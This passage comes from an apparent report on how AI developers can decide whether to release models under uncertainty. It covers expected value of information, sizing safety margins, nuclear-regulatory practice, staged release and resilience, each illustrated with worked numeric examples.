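In a simplified version of the earlier example, public release is worth $5 billion a year more than access for vetted partners. Suppose there is a 90% chance that release would cause $1 billion of expected harm a year, and a 10% chance that it would cause $20 billion.

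1. Without more information, the expected harm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or $2.9 billion. Release is worth $2.1 billion more than restriction, so the developer should release.
2. With perfect information, the developer would release in the low-harm case, gaining $4 billion, and restrict in the high-harm case, gaining nothing. The average is 0.9 × 4, or $3.6 billion.
3. The EVPI is 3.6 − 2.1, or $1.5 billion a year.

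Multiplying the chance that release is the wrong decision (10%) by the loss if it is ($20 billion − $5 billion = $15 billion) gives the same figure. With the lognormal curve used earlier and an error factor of 10, release has a 12.5% chance of being wrong and an average loss of $7.7 billion when it is, so the EVPI is about $970 million.

Perfect information here means knowing the risk, not what will happen. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, illustrate the difference with a hypothetical choice between three protective systems, such as flood defences. Knowing the highest load the system will ever face would be worth €1.88 million, but nobody can learn that in advance. Knowing everything engineers could in principle find out would be worth €0.92 million.

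The difference can be much larger for rare attacks. If a developer were certain that release adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $200 billion attack, studying the risk further could not help the developer decide. Knowing in advance whether the attack will happen would still be worth $975 million a year. An analyst who counted that amount as a benefit of research would badly overstate the case for research.

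### When a study is worth the wait

Real studies are imperfect. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of pointing to the correct case, whichever that is. If its result is alarming, the expected harm rises to $6.8 billion and the developer should restrict the model. There is an 8% chance that the trial prevents a $15 billion loss and an 18% chance that a false alarm makes the developer forgo a $4 billion gain. The trial is therefore worth $1.2 billion − $0.72 billion, or $480 million a year, about a third of the EVPI.

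If the trial were right only 70% of the time, it would be worth nothing. Even after an alarming result, the expected harm would be $4.9 billion, still just below the benefit, so the developer would release the model anyway.

Iskandar subtracts the cost of the study from its value. For AI, the money hardly matters. The $1.9 million that METR reports for the Active Site trial equals about eight hours of delay, if delay costs the developer $2.1 billion a year. The wait matters much more:

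longest worthwhile wait = life of the decision × 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 2.1)

The developer should wait at most ten weeks for the result if a newer model will replace this one after a year, and at most 19 weeks if the decision will last two years. The Active Site trial took more than a year to set up and run.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* identifies a shortage of talent, especially people who can run the operations, as the main barrier to more such trials, and recommends pooling efforts to build dedicated teams. A standing team could also start sooner, and by this calculation an earlier start is worth far more than a smaller budget.

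A developer whose best current choice is restriction loses nothing by keeping the model restricted during the study, so it only has to weigh the cost of the study against the chance of finding that release would be better.

### Studies that cannot change the choice

In Straub and colleagues' example, the best of the three systems costs €15 million and has an expected loss of €0.84 million, for a total of €15.84 million. The strongest system costs €17 million, so it would be the worse choice even if it never failed. Learning its exact strength is therefore worth nothing.

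Learning the strength of the cheapest system is worth the most, at €459,000, even though the engineers would provisionally reject that system. Similarly, a developer that plans to restrict a model may gain most by studying how well safeguards would hold up in the public service it has decided against.

A study can also fail because it covers too few inputs. In the earlier risk estimate with four independent inputs, each with an error factor of 3, perfect knowledge of any one input would be worth about $160 million a year. Perfect knowledge of all four would be worth about $780 million, more than four times as much, because moderate errors in several inputs can combine into a large error in the estimate.

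The Active Site trial is a real example. In their pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made completing the three core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimated gain is 32% of the success rate without AI, and the top of the interval is a gain of 135%, about 4.2 times as large. If a second trial of the same size gave the same central estimate, the top of the combined interval would fall to roughly 3.1 times the estimated gain.

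A release decision that could withstand a fivefold error in this input would already be safe from it. One that could withstand only a twofold error would still be fragile after the second trial. The second trial would settle the matter only if the break-even factor for this input lay between about 3.1 and 4.2. (A trial of newer models would answer a different question and could be worth much more.)

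### Sizing a safety margin

If more evidence would come too late, a developer can require the estimate to be well below its limit. The EU Code of Practice demands a margin without setting its size, but the size follows from the error factor k and the chance of wrongly approving a model that the developer will tolerate:

margin = k^(z ÷ 1.645)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution at which the probability in the upper tail equals the tolerated chance. For a tolerated chance of 5%, z is 1.645, so the margin equals the error factor.

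| Tolerated chance of wrongly approving | Error factor 3 | Error factor 10 | Error factor 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 6 | 14 |
| 5% | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1% | 4.7 | 26 | 120 |

Suppose the limit is one added percentage point, the error factor is 10, and the developer tolerates a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. The developer may then release a model only if its median estimate is 0.1 points or less. A model with an estimate of exactly 0.1 points has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, and models with lower estimates have a smaller chance.

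These margins are for medians. A mean already includes some allowance for error, and the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is never more than 3.9 times its mean. A developer that compares its mean estimate with the limit therefore needs a margin of no more than four to keep the chance of wrongly approving to 5%, however large its error factor is. Neither margin allows for a consistent bias. If the developer's medians are typically four times too low and its error factor is 10, a tenfold margin leaves a 26% chance of wrongly approving instead of 5%.

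The drawback of a margin is that it blocks some acceptable models. The next table gives the chance that a developer withholds a model, for different levels of true risk.

| True risk | Error factor 10, no margin | Error factor 10, tenfold margin | Error factor 3, threefold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the limit | 69% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Half the limit | 31% | 87% | 73% |
| A tenth of the limit | 5% | 50% | 4% |
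| A hundredth of the limit | Below 0.1% | 5% | Below 0.1% |

At an error factor of 10, the full margin blocks half of all models whose true risk is a tenth of the limit. Cutting the error factor to 3 would unblock nearly all of them without letting through a larger number of dangerous models. A calculation for a single model leaves out this benefit of better evidence.

A 5% tolerance is a convention, and it makes sense only if wrongly approving a model is about 19 times as bad as wrongly withholding one. In the two-case example, wrongly approving the model loses $15 billion and wrongly withholding it loses $4 billion, so the developer should accept up to a 21% chance that approval is wrong (4 ÷ (15 + 4)). A much stricter margin would cost more in lost benefits than it saved.

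### How nuclear regulators handle results near the limit

US nuclear regulators have a working procedure for this problem. It applies when a plant's owner uses a risk estimate to justify changing the plant or its operation. Under NUREG-1855, the guidance by Drouin and colleagues, the amount of scrutiny depends on how close the mean estimate is to the regulator's guideline.

| Mean risk estimate | What the regulator's staff usually do |
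|---|---|
| About ten times below the guideline, or lower | Accept a qualitative argument that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision |
| Within a factor of ten, but not close | Look harder at what peer reviewers found; an audit is unlikely |
| Slightly below or above | Expect extra protective measures, and probably audit the risk model |
| Clearly above | Refuse, unless the change reduces the plant's overall risk |

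The tenfold gap in the first row is stricter than it looks, because the staff measure it from the mean. At an error factor of 10, it leaves only about a 1% chance that the true risk exceeds the guideline. The staff are more lenient with the second row, keeping an application there even if the 95th percentile of the estimate comes close to the guideline.

An owner whose result is too close to the guideline has three options. The first is to narrow the change so that it doesn't affect anything the risk model leaves out. If the risk model omits fires, for example, the owner can leave all the equipment that limits fire damage as it is. Similarly, an AI developer that has assessed cyber risk but not biological risk could release an AI model that refuses advanced biology questions.

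The owner can also refine the analysis or add protective measures and monitoring. Drouin and colleagues warn that a measure has to match the danger. A person watching for fires helps against slow-growing ones but not against a sudden electrical explosion. Similarly, account bans stop an attacker who needs weeks of help but not one who needs a single answer.

Applicants who refine a risk estimate to meet a guideline have little reason to look as hard for assumptions that are too optimistic as for ones that are too cautious. In a hypothetical application that the guidance describes, the first results suggested that the risk could exceed the guideline. The analysts then removed some cautious assumptions about fires and added protective measures, and the new results met the guideline. Each correction may have been justified, but a separate nuclear regulator can still look for optimistic assumptions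 that the applicant missed. Most AI developers judge their own estimates, so they should have someone else search for errors in both directions before they accept a refined figure.

### Releasing a model in order to learn

Staged access makes a mistake less damaging and can produce evidence that no test before release could. Whether to study first or release first depends on how quickly the developer would notice high harm and whether the developer could then stop that harm. The table uses the two-case example again, under the assumption that harm builds up evenly over the year and stops when the developer withdraws the model.

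| Plan | Expected gain over restriction in the first year |
|---|---|
| Release with no possibility of withdrawal | $2.1 billion |
| Restrict for three months during a perfect study, then choose | $2.7 billion |
| Release, and withdraw after three months if harm is high | $3.2 billion |
| Release, and withdraw after nine months if harm is high | $2.5 billion |

For a hosted service, releasing first is better than waiting for the three-month study if the developer would detect high harm within about seven months. For downloadable weights, waiting is better because the developer can't act on what it learns after release.

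Drouin and colleagues describe a way to decide beforehand what should trigger a withdrawal. Some plant owners want to relax the special requirements for certain equipment, but there is no accepted model of how much less reliable the equipment would become. An owner therefore assumes that failures will rise by some factor, shows that the plant could tolerate this, and then monitors the equipment to check that failures stay below that level. A developer could use its break-even factor in the same way. If its decision would still be right at three times the expected misuse, and it expects 40 confirmed cases a month, it should tighten access well before the monthly count reaches 120.

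A limited first release can measure the rate only of events that are common enough to count. Suppose a developer gives 1% of its eventual users access for three months, which amounts to 0.25% of a full year's use. If full release would lead to 5,000 misuse attempts a year, the developer should see about 12 in the first stage. If full release would lead to two serious attacks a year, the chance of seeing one in the first stage is only 0.5%. Seeing no attacks in that stage would rule out, with 95% confidence, only full-release rates above about 1,200 a year. The developer therefore has to watch for earlier signs, such as jailbreaks and vetting failures, and estimate how often they lead to harm.

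The early users are also a poor sample, because developers choose vetted partners for their trustworthiness. These partners' behaviour provides evidence about the model's faults and usefulness but little about how criminals would use it.

Staged release fails when harm appears only after the developer has opened access to everyone. Someone who gets laboratory advice in the first month, for example, may not finish a weapon until long after that. Staging also fails when misuse looks like ordinary research, because the developer will take the lack of warnings as evidence that the model is safe. Even if the developer later withdraws the model, users keep what they learned from it.

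Publishing a model's weights raises all these problems at once. Earlier stages can still catch some faults, as with GLM-5.3, but a hosted stage tests the model with safeguards that people can remove once they have the weights. A good record as a hosted service is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The calculations so far require at least a rough probability for the high-harm case. If experts' estimates range from 5% to 40%, the developer has no single figure to use. Iskandar's approach is to repeat the calculation for every probability consistent with the evidence. In the two-case example, the EVPI is $0.75 billion at 5% and $2.4 billion at 40%, but it peaks at about $3.2 billion at 21%, where release and restriction are equally good. Checking only the two extremes would miss the probability at which a study is worth most.

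This range indicates what research could be worth, but not which option to choose. There are three approaches to choosing an option without relying on a single probability. The next table gives invented net benefits for three access levels, in billions of dollars a year.

| Access level | If harm is low | If harm is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners only | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Public service with safeguards | 3 | −3 | 3 |
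| Downloadable weights | 4 | −15 | 15 |

Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same case. If harm is low, a developer that chose vetted partners misses the $4 billion it could have gained by publishing the weights. The minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the public service.

The main objection to the rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the developer adds a crash programme to strengthen other organisations' defences, worth $3 billion if harm is high and −$10 billion if it is low. The programme's largest regret is $14 billion, so the rule rejects it. But including it raises the public service's largest regret to $6 billion, and the rule now selects vetted partners. A developer could therefore manipulate the result by choosing which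 options to list.

A strict form of precaution selects the option with the best worst case, which in the table is access for vetted partners. Iskandar thinks such a rule suits a regulator that wants protection against unsupported optimism, but notes that it can be very conservative when the evidence leaves a wide range of outcomes possible. A single extreme scenario can determine the choice, however unlikely it is. Precaution also gives no clear answer when restriction has its own dangers. If restricting the model would cost $4 billion in the high-harm case, because attackers had a rival's model and most defenders had nothing comparable, the public service would have the better worst case.

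In robust decision making, an analyst looks for an option that does acceptably well under many assumptions, then tries to repair it where it fails. The public service has the highest expected value whenever the chance of high harm is between about 8% and 50%, so the developer doesn't need to know whether that chance is 10% or 40%. Above 50%, the service does worse than vetted access. If the developer could detect high harm and withdraw the service after three months, the loss in that case would fall from $3 billion to $0.75 billion, and the service would be worthwhile up to an 80% chance of high harm.

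The weakness of this approach is that the analyst chooses which assumptions to test. Counting the cases in which an option does well treats every case as equally likely, which is an assumption about probability that no one has defended. Commey's comparison of release policies had this problem, since its results depended heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

Of the three, robust decision making seems the most useful for release decisions, because it shows which probabilities would matter and encourages developers to improve their options. Minimax regret is reasonable for choosing between options that remain close. Precaution is easiest to defend when the possible loss is permanent and restriction has few downsides. Iskandar recommends that developers choose a rule before seeing the results.

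### Relying on resilience instead of probabilities

Some researchers would put the effort into resilience instead of prediction. In 2026, three researchers published *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. According to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the guide proposes that governments make society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and staying able to adapt as knowledge improves. Backups and tested recovery plans, for example, would help whether AI made cyberattacks slightly or much more frequent.

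RAND, an American research organisation, also argues that if damaging AI incidents become common, a country or company that adopts AI later but manages the risks better could gain more in the long run than the one that developed it first.

Resilience can make a decision less sensitive to errors in risk estimates. Suppose a programme to improve hospital ventilation costs $500 million a year, and a government estimates that it would prevent $1 billion a year of harm from AI-assisted epidemics. The programme stops being worthwhile if that estimate is more than twice the true value. If the ventilation also prevents $400 million a year of harm from ordinary infections, the programme is worthwhile unless the estimate for AI-assisted epidemics is more than ten times the true value.

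But governments can't pay for every kind of resilience, and choosing between programmes requires some view of the risks. If one programme would cut the damage from epidemics by 20% and another, at the same cost, would cut the damage from cyberattacks by 50%, the first is better only if the expected damage from epidemics is more than 2.5 times as large. CETaS's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for UK policymakers, encourages the government to evaluate whether its measures succeed. For rare disasters, this evaluation also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the measures.

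Choosing between the programmes requires less precise probabilities than a release decision does, because an error that makes both risks look ten times too large leaves the choice unchanged. A developer deciding whether to release a model can still count existing resilience, since halving the damage from an attack would double the break-even factor for release from 5 to 10 in the original example. It should not count defences that a government has only promised to build.
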